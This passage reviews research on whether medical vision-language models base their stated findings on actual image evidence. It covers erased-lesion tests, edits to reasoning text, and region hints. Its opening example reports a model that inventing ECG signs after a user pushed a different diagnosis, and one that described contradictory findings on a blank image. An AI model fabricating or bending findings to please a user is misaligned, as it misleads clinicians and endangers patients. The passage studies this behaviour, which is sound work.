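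An example in *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) shows that the signs a model names can change while the image stays the same. Given a recording of the heart's electrical activity, a model correctly diagnosed a heart attack in the front wall. It ruled out the back wall because the recording lacked the tall R waves it would have expected from a heart attack there. After the user argued for the back wall, the model reported tall R waves in the same recording. Given a blank image, the model first said it could see nothing, then described two incompatible findings, withdrew them and answered anyway. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often this happens.

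*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) edits the model's written reasoning instead of the image. An editing model changes one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or the severity, so that a reader relying on the text alone would reach a different answer. This kind of edit can test whether the answer follows the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning describes the image correctly, because a model may faithfully follow its own false description.

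Pointing a model to the right part of an image can make its findings more accurate. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected spoken reasoning from 501 radiologists on about 50,000 chest X-rays, along with the image regions they traced as they spoke. Giving a model these regions as a hint, without retraining it, recovered missed findings and reduced invented ones. This improvement doesn't show which signs in a region the model used.

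Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a preprint, came closer to the direct test by replacing lesions with realistic tissue. The images included colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and brain MRI, and the models answered questions such as whether the image contained a polyp. As a control, the same software made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The main score is

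share of "absent" or "refer" answers with the lesion erased − the same share with the control edit,

where "refer" means passing the case to a doctor. A model that answers "absent" to 55% of erased lesions and 15% of intact ones scores 0.40. A model that always answers "absent" scores 0, so caution alone can't raise the score.

Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. Their scores ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images, reported 9.6% and scored 0.758. But it found none of the 48 collapsed lungs in a separate set of X-rays, partly, according to Gurram, because the training data contained very few such cases. After retraining with more of them, the model found 53 of 100 in new patients.

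The erasures were imperfect. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images Gurram had edited, still called the finding present in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be correct responses to signs that the editing left behind. The evidence for successful erasure was better for colonoscopies, and most of the physicians' positive readings came from other images. On colonoscopies, the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, while MedScope-4B reported 1%.

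Gurram's questions already name the finding, so the models don't choose which features to cite. The results show that an answer can stay the same after its main evidence is removed, but they don't compare the reasons a model lists with the effect of removing each one. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes an earlier, coarser comparison of this kind by Javadov and colleagues. They ask a model how much it depends on a whole type of input, such as the image, then remove that input and check whether the model's behaviour matches its claim. They used general benchmarks, not medical ones. Checking a single clinical sign this way would require an edit that removes the sign and little else, and the physicians' readings show that this is hard even for a whole lesion.
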